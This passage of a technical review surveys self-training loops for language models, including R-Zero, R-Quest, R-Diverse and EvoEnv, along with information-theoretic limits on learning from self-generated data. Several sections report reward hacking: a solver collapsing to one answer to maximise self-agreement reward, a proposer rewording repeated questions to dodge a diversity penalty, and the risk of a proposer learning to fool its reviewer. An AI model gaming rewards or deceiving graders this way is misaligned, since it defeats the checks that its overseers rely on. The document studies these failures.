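If training raises the share of 25s to 70% and shrinks the other answers' shares in proportion, the correct answer's share falls from 40% to about 22%. The question still passes the filter, and the next vote is even more likely to pick 25. Once agreement rises past the filter's upper limit, the loop discards the question as too easy, and the solver keeps its mistake.

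R-Zero takes only ten answers per question, so the label also depends on luck. In this example, 25 gets the most votes about half the time and 24 just over a third of the time, and the rest are ties. The right answer, 24, will sometimes become the label, but on average the loop pushes the solver towards 25.

If the percentages had been reversed, the same procedure would have taught the solver the right answer, because voting strengthens whichever answer is ahead, even slightly. A loop that grades this way improves the solver as long as the right answer is the most common one on enough of the training questions.

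### Confident error

Because R-Zero writes its own questions, bad votes are hard to separate from bad questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using existing mathematics problems and withholding the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the majority answer scored 1. Throughout training, new votes came from the latest version of the model.

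On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the training score rose sharply. The model had begun to write a nearly random string of tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

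A solver that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without doing any mathematics. On MATH, the model collapsed in this way after more than two passes through the data.

The early success is also hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues improved the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, so the fact that training on votes matched training on true answers doesn't show that the votes caused the improvement.

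Repeating the vote during training seems to have added little. When Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and trained on those fixed labels, the model did about as well and training was more stable. After they trained the model on test questions without their answers, its majority answers were only slightly more accurate than the original model's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from raising the accuracy of single attempts to what the model could already reach by voting.

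Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse through three passes, even when agreement alone determined which problems were easy. Performance came close to that of training on the whole set with true answers. R-Zero's filter does nearly the opposite. It discards high-agreement questions, which have the most reliable labels but give the solver less to learn from.

### Why the filter keeps bad questions

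In R-Zero, the questions deteriorate as well as the labels. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, the share was only 27.6%.

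The filter was making the training data worse. Those percentages imply that it kept invalid questions at about 1.7 times the rate of valid ones.

The answer to "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" is 8 if the endpoints don't count and 10 if they do. A solver that chooses each reading half the time produces 50% agreement, which earns the proposer the maximum reward and passes the filter. A well-posed question gets the same result only if its difficulty matches the solver's current ability. As the solver improves, its answers to the well-posed question converge and the filter drops that question, but its answers to the ambiguous question can stay split.

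In a larger sample from R-Zero's training data, 29% of the invalid questions had contradictory conditions, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% were missing information. When a question has no right answer, the solver has to guess what the question meant or invent a condition, and its guesses can easily produce moderate agreement.

Huang and colleagues presented the filter as quality control, because very low agreement often indicates a bad question. Removing it lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and its general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter removes garbled questions on which the answers scatter, but also valid questions that the solver answers consistently. So it can improve training by concentrating on questions with mixed results, while still raising the proportion of invalid ones.

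To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version. In the second, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, with instructions to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. Training on the original version raised the model's score from 46.17 to 46.54, almost no gain, while training on the repaired version raised it to 49.91.

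This is good evidence that invalid questions hold the solver back. The size of the effect is less certain, because a stronger model's repairs may have improved the questions in other ways.

### The same exercise in different words

The proposer also learned to repeat the same types of question without triggering the repetition penalty. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 filtered questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical structure, and three types made up 59.5% of them. In a related analysis, the share of questions in the five most common types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

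R-Zero's penalty missed much of this because BLEU compares wording, and it split the largest type of question into 22 groups. If one type fills 30% of a batch and BLEU puts all of it in a single group, each question loses 0.30 from its reward. Dividing the same questions evenly among 22 groups reduces that loss to less than 0.014. The proposer can therefore keep asking the same type of question and reduce the penalty by changing the names, numbers or notation.

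The penalty still did some good. Without it, the 4B model's mathematics average was 45.8 instead of 49.1.

### Rise and fall

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a 0.6B model peaked after one round and a 4B model after three, and both then declined. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer on Qwen3-4B-Base. Its score peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the starting model's.

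By then, the most common answer to a valid question was right only 2% of the time, counting missing answers as wrong. Only 49% of the questions were valid, so roughly one question in a hundred had a correct label.

The decline can begin later than round three. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with different training settings. Accuracy on MATH peaked at 48.7% in round nine and ended at 44.3%.

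Another of their 15-round runs fell much further, from 43.0% in round four to 28.9%. Their main text calls this run R-Zero, but their appendices describe a simpler loop that graded answers against known ones instead of taking a vote. If the appendices are right, false pseudo-labels can't explain this drop.

Loss of variety may explain some of it. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems that the solver answered correctly at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The average number of different correct methods it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Accuracy on single attempts also fell, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

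### Teaching the solver to reject questions

*Questioning the Questions* also proposes a fix, R-Quest, which adds two checks to R-Zero, one for whether a question is valid and one for whether it is new.

For the validity check, the solver attempts each question nine times and can answer "INVALID" if it finds a flaw. If more than half of the attempts answer "INVALID", the proposer receives a negative reward and the filter drops the question. Questions that pass go on to the usual vote.

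For the novelty check, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the batch. If any of them is essentially the same exercise, the proposer earns nothing. When a fraction p of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is about

$$(1-p)^8$$

A question passes 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, but only 6% of the time if its type makes up 30%. Changing the names or numbers in a question no longer helps the proposer, because the model compares what the questions ask.

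R-Quest scored 51.92 after ten rounds, its best result and 5.75 points above the starting model. It at least matched R-Zero's peak in every round. Li and colleagues counted at least 94% of its questions as valid from round four onwards. The loop eventually collapsed without the validity check, whereas it declined more gently without the novelty check and stayed above the starting model.

R-Quest, however, relied partly on a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. Before the loop began, GPT-5.6-Sol labelled 2,240 questions from R-Zero's training data as valid or invalid and worked out answers to the valid ones. Further checks, some by people, removed answers that seemed unreliable. The solver trained on 1,943 of these questions, including 802 with reference answers. R-Quest made no further calls to GPT-5.6-Sol after that, but this material made up 10% of the solver's training data in every later round.

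The initial training alone raised the score by 0.9 points, from 46.17 to 47.07, so it doesn't directly account for most of the gain. The repeated practice might account for more. R-Zero had neither the initial training nor the practice. Li and colleagues don't report an R-Zero run with both but without the new checks, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of checking questions from the benefit of regularly seeing correct answers.

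The validity check is also crude. After ten rounds, the solver rejected 86% of invalid questions in a held-out test with one attempt at each, but judging by its overall accuracy, it also rejected about 40% of valid ones. A proposer can easily replace rejected questions, but the check might reject difficult questions more often than easy ones, because a solver that can't find an answer may decide that there isn't one.

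R-Quest did not make the votes reliable either. In round ten, the most common answer to a valid question was right 55% of the time, far above R-Zero's 2%. Many labels were therefore still false, even though the loop's performance had not yet declined.

### Remembering earlier questions

R-Zero penalises repetition only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without losing reward. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) stores the questions from earlier rounds and reduces the proposer's reward if a new question closely resembles any one of them or is too similar to the collection as a whole.

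To compare questions by more than their wording, R-Diverse has a separate 7B coding model write a short program that solves each one. Another model converts the programs into lists of numbers, which the loop compares. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits may then count as the same exercise as one about cars and motorcycles. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero peaked and then fell back to 42.9. The questions also became harder. Graded against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the starting model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right but only 39% of the fifth round's. After five rounds of training, the solver got 50.5% of the fifth round's questions right.

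Other researchers found a smaller advantage. *Questioning the Questions* reimplemented R-Diverse from its published description and got a best score of 49.82, against 49.10 for R-Zero. The original experiments had put R-Diverse 3.5 points ahead.

R-Diverse didn't prevent the eventual decline either. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, its accuracy on MATH peaked at 49.9% in round eight and fell to 45.5% by round 15. A memory of old questions can stop the proposer from repeating itself, but it can't correct a false pseudo-label. R-Diverse also relies on two outside models, one larger than the 4B solver, though neither supplies answers for training.

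### Stopping before the decline

A simpler fix is to stop training when accuracy is near its peak. Shafayat and colleagues could find that point using correct answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test they tried.

Wang and colleagues, who also derive an information-theoretic limit on closed loops, propose a rule that needs no correct answers. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for the small model to predict:

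$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

D_t is the text from round t, and ℓ̄ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model trained on D_{t−1}. If the new round closely resembles the old one, C_t is near zero. Training stops when C_t stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

The researchers applied the rule to six existing loops. These are the resulting accuracies on MATH, with the round in brackets:

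| Loop | Best result | Stopped by the rule | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop marked against known answers | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 47.9% (8) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 48.4% (7) | 45.5% |
| Average of all six | 47.2% | 46.3% | 39.0% |

On average, the rule avoided about 90% of the loss from training for too long. It accounts for most of the benefit of the full method, ATRI, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers during training.

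The rule measures how unfamiliar the new material is, not whether it is correct. If a proposer kept producing new kinds of nonsense, C_t could stay high while the solver got worse. The rule worked on the six loops because they became repetitive before they declined. Checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers did slightly better, averaging 47.0%. Either way, stopping early preserves the solver's gains but doesn't raise its peak.

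## Whether a closed loop can create information

R-Zero and related systems declined because of problems such as false pseudo-labels and repetitive questions, which better design might remove. An argument from information theory would limit every closed loop, however well designed. The argument is valid, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information, and a model can gain a great deal from doing that computation.

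### The case for a limit

Everything a model writes depends on its weights and on random choices during sampling. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. Let X stand for the target of training, P_t for the model's weights at round t, and Q_t for the training data that the model generates. Training then combines P_t and Q_t into new weights, P_{t+1}:

$$X \longrightarrow P_t \longrightarrow (P_t, Q_t) \longrightarrow P_{t+1}$$

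Each item in this chain depends on X only through the item before it. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that no step in such a chain can add information about X:

$$I(X;Q_t) \le I(X;P_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(X;P_{t+1}) \le I(X;P_t)$$

Here I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits of uncertainty about A that knowing B removes on average.

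Suppose a fair coin decides which of two towns will host a festival, and a model trained on news reports names the right town in 90% of such cases. Its weights carry about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the town with certainty. If the model writes a thousand articles about the festival, votes on them and trains on the winners, its successors will still be right at most 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that generation and training use no signal about X except the weights. It holds for any training algorithm and any filter that meet this condition. Self-grading and majority votes meet it because they depend only on the weights and random noise. Wang and colleagues note that outside data or checks against true answers violate the assumption.

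The inequality doesn't explain why loops get worse. Wang and colleagues' simple loop checked its answers against known correct ones, so it received outside information in every round, but its accuracy still fell by 14 points after round four.

The inequality also constrains little in mathematics. Mutual information measures uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently. The thousandth digit of pi is fixed, so its entropy is zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 whether or not a model has learned to calculate it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are sceptical about self-improvement, but they too treat the inequality as an upper limit that doesn't determine how much of the available information a practical method can reach.

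### Information that takes work to extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that Claude Shannon's theory, the source of the inequality, assumes an observer with unlimited computation. They propose two measures for observers with limited computation.

One way to send someone a dataset in few bits is to send a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections wherever the predictions are wrong. A longer program may capture more patterns and so need fewer corrections. The data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") is the length of the program that makes the whole message shortest, among all programs that run within a time limit T. It measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that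 observer.

Formally, for data D and programs M that run within time T,

$$M^* = \arg\min_{M}\left\{|M| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{M(D)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(D) = |M^*|, \qquad H_T(D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{M^*(D)}\right]$$

where |M| is the program's length in bits, M(D) is the probability it gives the data, S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy.

The string 010101… scores low on both measures, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since there is nothing to learn. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, Shannon's measure gives the output at most 256 bits, because an unlimited observer could work out the seed. If the generator is secure, an observer with realistic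 limits can't work out the seed and sees nearly a million bits of randomness. So a deterministic calculation has created information for that observer, but only randomness it can't learn from.

Finzi and colleagues also found calculations that create structure. In an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple pattern. Under rule 30, they learned nothing because the results looked random. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity.

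Finzi and colleagues prove stronger results about noise than about structure. They prove that computation can create large amounts of apparent randomness, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. For structure, they prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The evidence that simple calculations can produce a lot of learnable structure comes from experiments.

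DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known example, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and reached superhuman strength. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited time could find it by working through every possible continuation, and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's training. Real players can't search that far, so for them the trained network contains a great deal of information that they couldn't work out from the rules alone.

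A defender of the limit could reply that the rules are a signal from outside the weights, because they determine who won each game. But in Shannon's terms the rules could add only a few pages' worth of information, and Finzi and colleagues put the information in AlphaZero's weights at megabytes.

### Forwards and backwards

The amount a limited observer can learn also depends on the order in which the data arrive. Let A be a random string of n bits, and let B = f(A), where f is a one-way permutation. It is easy to compute B from A but infeasible to recover A from B. In Shannon's theory the pair contains n bits whichever comes first, because an unlimited observer could recover A by trying every input. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order matters to an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n:

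$$H_{\text{poly}}(A \mid B) + H_{\text{poly}}(B) > H_{\text{poly}}(B \mid A) + H_{\text{poly}}(A) + \omega(\log n)$$

The last term, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, comes from the difficulty of reversing a one-way function. If a fast program could predict A from B with only c log₂ n bits of uncertainty left, guesses drawn from its predictions would be right with a probability of at least 1 in nᶜ. That is too high, because fast programs can reverse a one-way function only with a probability that shrinks faster than any such fraction.

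One-way functions are too hard for a solver to learn from, but chess records are hard to reverse and still learnable. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from them. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players had reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on the second format matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Both formats contained the same games, so the gain came from making the model do more work on the same information.

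### Structure that is useless or false

Finzi and colleagues do not equate epiplexity with value. A model can absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the intended task.

High epiplexity doesn't make data true, either. If AlphaZero had trained under faulty rules that let bishops jump over pawns, its games would have been about as rich in patterns as real ones, and it would have learned a deep theory of the wrong game. Similarly, a language model that writes its own questions and pseudo-labels can learn rich patterns that are based on a consistent mistake.

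The reply shows that a closed loop can teach a model something, but not that any particular loop will. It also applies only to conclusions that follow from what the model already has, so no amount of computation will reveal which town won the coin toss.

### Measuring a self-play loop

Liu and colleagues applied epiplexity to self-play on coding tasks, using the setup from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 system, in which a proposer writes three types of task. In deduction, the solver gets a program and an input and must predict the output. In abduction, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces the output. In induction, it gets input-output pairs and must write the program.

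They estimated epiplexity by training a model on the tasks and adding up how much it had to learn:

$$S \approx \sum_i \left(\log \tfrac{1}{M_i(z_i)} - \log \tfrac{1}{M_{\text{final}}(z_i)}\right)$$

M_i is the model just before it trains on z_i, the i-th piece of data, and M_final is the model after training. The total is low for random data, because the model never gets better at predicting them, and for very simple data, because the model learns them almost at once.

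Induction tasks had by far the highest epiplexity, and stronger proposers wrote tasks with more of it. But over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual rewards don't keep giving the model new things to learn.

The measurement is hard to interpret, though, because low epiplexity could mean that a model has either memorised the data or understood them. As the solver's size increased, the epiplexity of the same tasks first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the larger models had switched to memorising. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar fall with rule 54, but there the model, given enough computation, had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed a large collection of shortcuts. The experiments were also small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other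 researchers have not yet widely validated the measure.

They propose three conditions for continued progress:

- **Asymmetric co-evolution.** Setting and grading tasks must stay easier than solving them, and each improvement in the solver must carry over to the proposer and grader. One method is to work backwards from a strong solver's output, for example by taking a piece of code and writing the task that it solves.
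- **Capacity growth.** The model needs more weights, or more computation per answer, as the tasks get richer. Otherwise it starts to fail because it runs out of room to reason, and those failures teach it little.
- **Proactive information seeking.** The proposer should look for outside material that addresses the solver's current weaknesses, instead of drawing on a fixed collection.

These proposals are plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't build a loop that meets all three and show that it keeps improving. AlphaZero is evidence against the third as a general requirement, since it went from random play to superhuman chess given only the rules. The requirement is much more convincing for facts about the world, where the data processing inequality applies in full.

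### Retraining with no grader, and with a flawed one

The inequality allows a loop to keep all its information, but real loops lose some. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), in which each generation of a model trained on text generated by the previous one, with no grader to select it.

When a model trains on its own samples, rare outputs disappear first. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model generates 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor that copies the frequencies in those samples will never produce the phrase, and neither will later generations trained the same way. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. They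 call this model collapse.

They also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. Later generations predicted real text worse than the first, but the damage was minor when each round's training set kept 10% of the original data. Zenil and colleagues point out that the share of real data can even shrink towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. In their simple model, each round removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to its share of real data. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the error, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never remove the last 29% or so.

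Most self-training loops do select what they train on, so these results don't directly apply to them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when an imperfect grader does the selecting. They worked with linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients θ that relate inputs to outputs. The grader has its own central estimate, θ_c, and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to what θ_c predicts. Let d_k be the average squared distance between the model's estimate and θ_c after k rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. Yi and colleagues prove that

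$$d_k \le \rho^{2k} d_0 + \text{noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the grader's estimate, not at the truth.

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 2, the grader's estimate is 2.3 and the model starts at 1.5. If each round halves the distance to 2.3, the model moves to 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.25. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, then climbs back towards 0.3, even though the grader hasn't changed. A model that started at 1.9 would end up with a larger error than it began with.

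In this theory, a stricter grader doesn't change where the model ends up. It only gets the model there faster.

Yi and colleagues tried the same procedure on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real examples. In each round, a grader trained on 60,000 real examples kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker graders, progress stopped early or reversed.

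The grader in these experiments was trained on far more real data than the generator, so it supplied outside information. In a closed loop, the grader has only the information the model already has, so training can at best teach the model to produce what it can already recognise as good.

### Approving updates automatically

A model that modifies itself also needs a way to decide which modifications to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats each version of an agent as a program and proves that no automatic procedure can always reach a correct decision about a proposed replacement, accepting it if it is better and rejecting it otherwise.

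The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program scores 0. Now consider a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. The replacement outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong in both cases, because it either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

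The same trick defeats a procedure that only has to find one improvement when a list of proposals contains any. It also defeats gates that use randomness and are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad replacement harder to find, but it still exists.

The theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement, and it doesn't apply to decisions that involve a person. A gate can avoid every bad update by accepting only updates proven to be improvements, but it will then miss infinitely many good ones.

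A guarantee is possible again, though only for the time-limited score, if there are limits on each candidate's running time, the number of candidates, and the time taken to generate each one. The gate can then test every candidate. The self-referential trick fails because a candidate that ran the whole testing procedure inside itself would exceed its time limit and score 0.

That restriction can hide real losses. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves every task in a set but always exceeds the time limit. With ten tasks, its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update lets the program solve one task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another. The gate accepts each update because the measured score rises. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. They recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with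 a longer time limit.

This result is more relevant to ordinary training loops. These loops already limit running times and the number of attempts, so the impossibility theorem hardly applies to them, but the model can easily lose abilities that the tests don't measure.

### When a program does the grading

Replacing the model's own judgement with an executable grader, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, changes which of these limits matter.

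If people wrote the tests, the grades carry information from outside the weights, and the data processing bound no longer applies. If the model wrote them, the only outside contribution is the programming language's rules for running code. Those rules contain very little information in Shannon's sense, but AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and Go from an equally small set of rules. Running a program can give the model results that it could not have predicted reliably, and the model can learn from them. The bound still applies to facts that no program can compute.

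Executable grading can also prevent model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a model on arithmetic solutions written by another model. Without any checking, the new model did worse than the original, even with 50 times as much training data. When a perfect grader selected the solutions, accuracy nearly doubled. On a scale from 0.5 for random selection to 1 for perfect grading, the grader only had to score around 0.6 for the new model to overtake the original.

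Yi and colleagues' result suggests that such a loop will end up producing programs that pass the tests. If the tests miss a case, further training won't tend to correct the error, and a time limit on the tests can hide the loss of slow but correct methods.

None of this gives the proposer an incentive to keep writing worthwhile tasks. In Liu and colleagues' self-play experiment, the amount of learnable structure did not rise steadily, even though a program checked the answers.

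## Tasks that code or a proof checker can grade

A vote among a model's answers selects the most common one, even when it is wrong. If the model instead writes a correct grading program, that program can accept right answers the model would rarely find, and it applies the same test as the solver changes. The model still has to judge whether the program grades the intended task, and models often get this wrong.

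### Computing the answer or planting it

A model can set itself a task that it can't reliably solve in prose, and grade it by writing a program that computes the answer. For example, the task could be to find the 200th number in a sequence that starts 1, 1, where each new number is three times the last one plus twice the one before, keeping only the final three digits. The sequence continues 5, 17, 61, 217, 773, 753. A few lines of Python can compute the 200th number. A model working in prose has to carry out 198 steps, and if it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will reach the correct answer in about 14% of attempts.

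The model can also choose the answer first and build the problem around it. Suppose the proposer picks 8 and 13, adds them to get 21, and mixes in 3, 4 and 10. It then asks for numbers from {3, 4, 8, 10, 13} that sum to 21. The proposer started with a valid combination, so only the solver has to search for one.

The planted answer, 8 + 13, isn't the only correct one, because 3 + 8 + 10 also makes 21. A grader that accepted only the planted answer would reject it, so the grader has to check the sum. It also has to check that the numbers come from the list and that none is used more often than it appears there. Otherwise it would accept 4 + 4 + 13, which uses the 4 twice, or "21" by itself.

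Grading by comparison with the planted answer doesn't work for longer lists. Twenty whole numbers between 1 and 50 have about a million subsets, and no subset sums to more than 1,000. On average, more than a thousand subsets share each possible sum, so nearly every correct answer differs from the planted one. A longer list doesn't always make the puzzle harder, because it can also have more correct answers.

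If a model can write and run the program that computes a task's answer, it can already do the task, so training on such tasks teaches it to solve them without running the program. Planted problems can be hard even for a model that runs code, because for some of them nobody knows a fast program that finds the answer. Subset-sum is an example when the list is long and the numbers are enormous, although a simple program solves it quickly when the numbers are small.

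Whether solving is harder than checking in general is the P versus NP question, which remains open. But a training loop only requires that its own tasks be harder for its solver to solve than they are to check.

### An environment instead of a question

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in a training loop called EvoEnv. One model acts as proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes environments, Python programs that each generate any number of tasks of one type and grade the answers.

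An environment works in three steps:

$$(z, a) = G(\sigma, \delta), \qquad x = \Pi(z), \qquad R = S(y, z, a)$$

G takes a random seed σ and a difficulty setting δ and produces the task details z and a reference answer a. Π turns z into a written question x. The solver receives only x and replies with y. S extracts the answer from y and scores it. In a subset-sum environment, G plants the numbers and adds the distractors, Π writes the question, and S checks the sum and counts how often each number appears.

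An environment's code is fixed once it enters the training pool, so the solver cannot change which answers count as correct. In R-Zero, by contrast, a confident mistake could become the reference answer.

EvoEnv starts with ten human-written environments, four of them adapted from programming competitions. They cover problems such as sorting a list, packing a knapsack and finding the winner of a number game. The loop uses no other outside questions or answers.

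### Five automatic checks

Each new environment has to pass five checks, in order:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code is valid Python and contains the expected functions |
| 2 | It runs with several seeds and difficulty settings |
| 3 | The same seed always produces the same task and answer |
| 4 | Different seeds and settings produce different tasks and answers |
| 5 | The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones, and the parser doesn't leak the reference answer |

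An environment can pass all five and still grade the wrong task. Suppose the task is to find the fewest coins that make a given amount, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and the code always takes the largest coin that fits. To make 6, it takes 4, 1 and 1, although two 3s would do. The code runs, gives consistent results and accepts its own reference answer. Of the amounts from 1 to 10, it gets only 6 and 10 wrong, so a solver that answered all ten correctly would score 80%.

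Similar mistakes were common. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review 79 environments that had passed all five checks, and it flagged 35 of them (44%) as containing bugs.

### Why the reviewer's approval earns nothing

EvoEnv therefore adds a review by the model being trained. The model reads the code, some sample tasks with their reference answers, and examples of how the scorer treats different replies. It then looks for mismatches between the question and the code. The review runs three times, and a single rejection keeps the environment out of the solver's training.

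GPT-5.4 had judged 35 of the 79 environments buggy. One review by a 4B model caught 12 of them, and a majority vote of three reviews caught 11. The strict rule, which rejects an environment after any one objection, caught 30 but also rejected five that GPT-5.4 had judged correct. If GPT-5.4's verdicts are right, about 9% of the environments that survived the strict rule were buggy.

The reviewer was good at spotting code like the coin program, which takes a shortcut where the question asks for the best answer. It was worse at spotting code that used a detail the question left out. For example, if the question about the number sequence omitted "keep only the final three digits", a solver that followed it perfectly would match the reference answer only for the first seven numbers.

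Shi and colleagues expect the difficulty check, which tests environments on the solver, to stop buggy environments that the review misses. It will stop environments that reject every answer. But the coin and sequence environments accept some correct answers and reject others, so they can pass as moderately difficult.

The proposer earns no reward for passing the review. If it did, training could teach it to write code that convinces the reviewer, whether or not the code is correct. A rejected environment can still earn the proposer credit for passing the automatic checks, for difficulty and for novelty, but the solver never trains on it.

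This removes the direct incentive but not every influence. The proposer and reviewer share weights, so training one changes the other. Environments that pass review can also become examples for the proposer, which makes it more likely to produce flaws that the reviewer tends to miss.

### Difficulty and novelty

To measure difficulty, the solver attempts eight tasks from the new environment, once each. If it gets none right or all eight right, the environment stays out. Otherwise the proposer's difficulty reward depends on â, the share of correct answers:

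$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat a - 0.3)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

where σ_a sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak at 0.3. R-Zero's reward peaks at one half. Shi and colleagues chose a lower target because a solver soon outgrows tasks that it already gets right half the time.

The measurement can mislead because it averages over different tasks. If half of an environment's tasks are trivial and the other half impossible, â will be about 0.5. But during training the solver makes eight attempts at the same task, so those attempts would be all correct or all wrong, and the scores would give GRPO no training signal.

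For novelty, a separate model converts the question template and the code of each environment into lists of numbers, called embeddings. EvoEnv compares these with the embeddings of every environment it has already admitted:

$$\text{sim}(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{u'}\cos(u_e, u') + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{v'}\cos(v_e, v')$$

Here u_e is the embedding of the new question template, v_e is that of the new code, and u′ and v′ range over the earlier ones. An environment with a similarity of 0.8 or more is excluded. Comparing code helps catch old puzzles retold with a new story, which R-Zero's comparison of wording often missed. The proposer also receives a bonus for novelty, and the bonus grows when recent environments resemble old ones.

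### What EvoEnv achieved

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. These are the average scores:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| DAPO problems with known answers | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed environments written by people | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
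| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

The Thinking model was already strong, and both fixed training sets made it worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that a fixed set stops helping once the solver has outgrown it or when the set is a poor match for the solver.

The size of EvoEnv's own gain on that model is less certain. More than 60% of the improvement came from three of the eight benchmarks, each scored from a single run. On the five competition sets, where each score averages 16 runs, the gain was about 1.5 points.

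Scores during training give better evidence that the proposer kept up with the solver. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments got harder, while accuracy on 50 unseen, human-written environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. The accuracy of a solver trained on fixed environments stayed near 72%.

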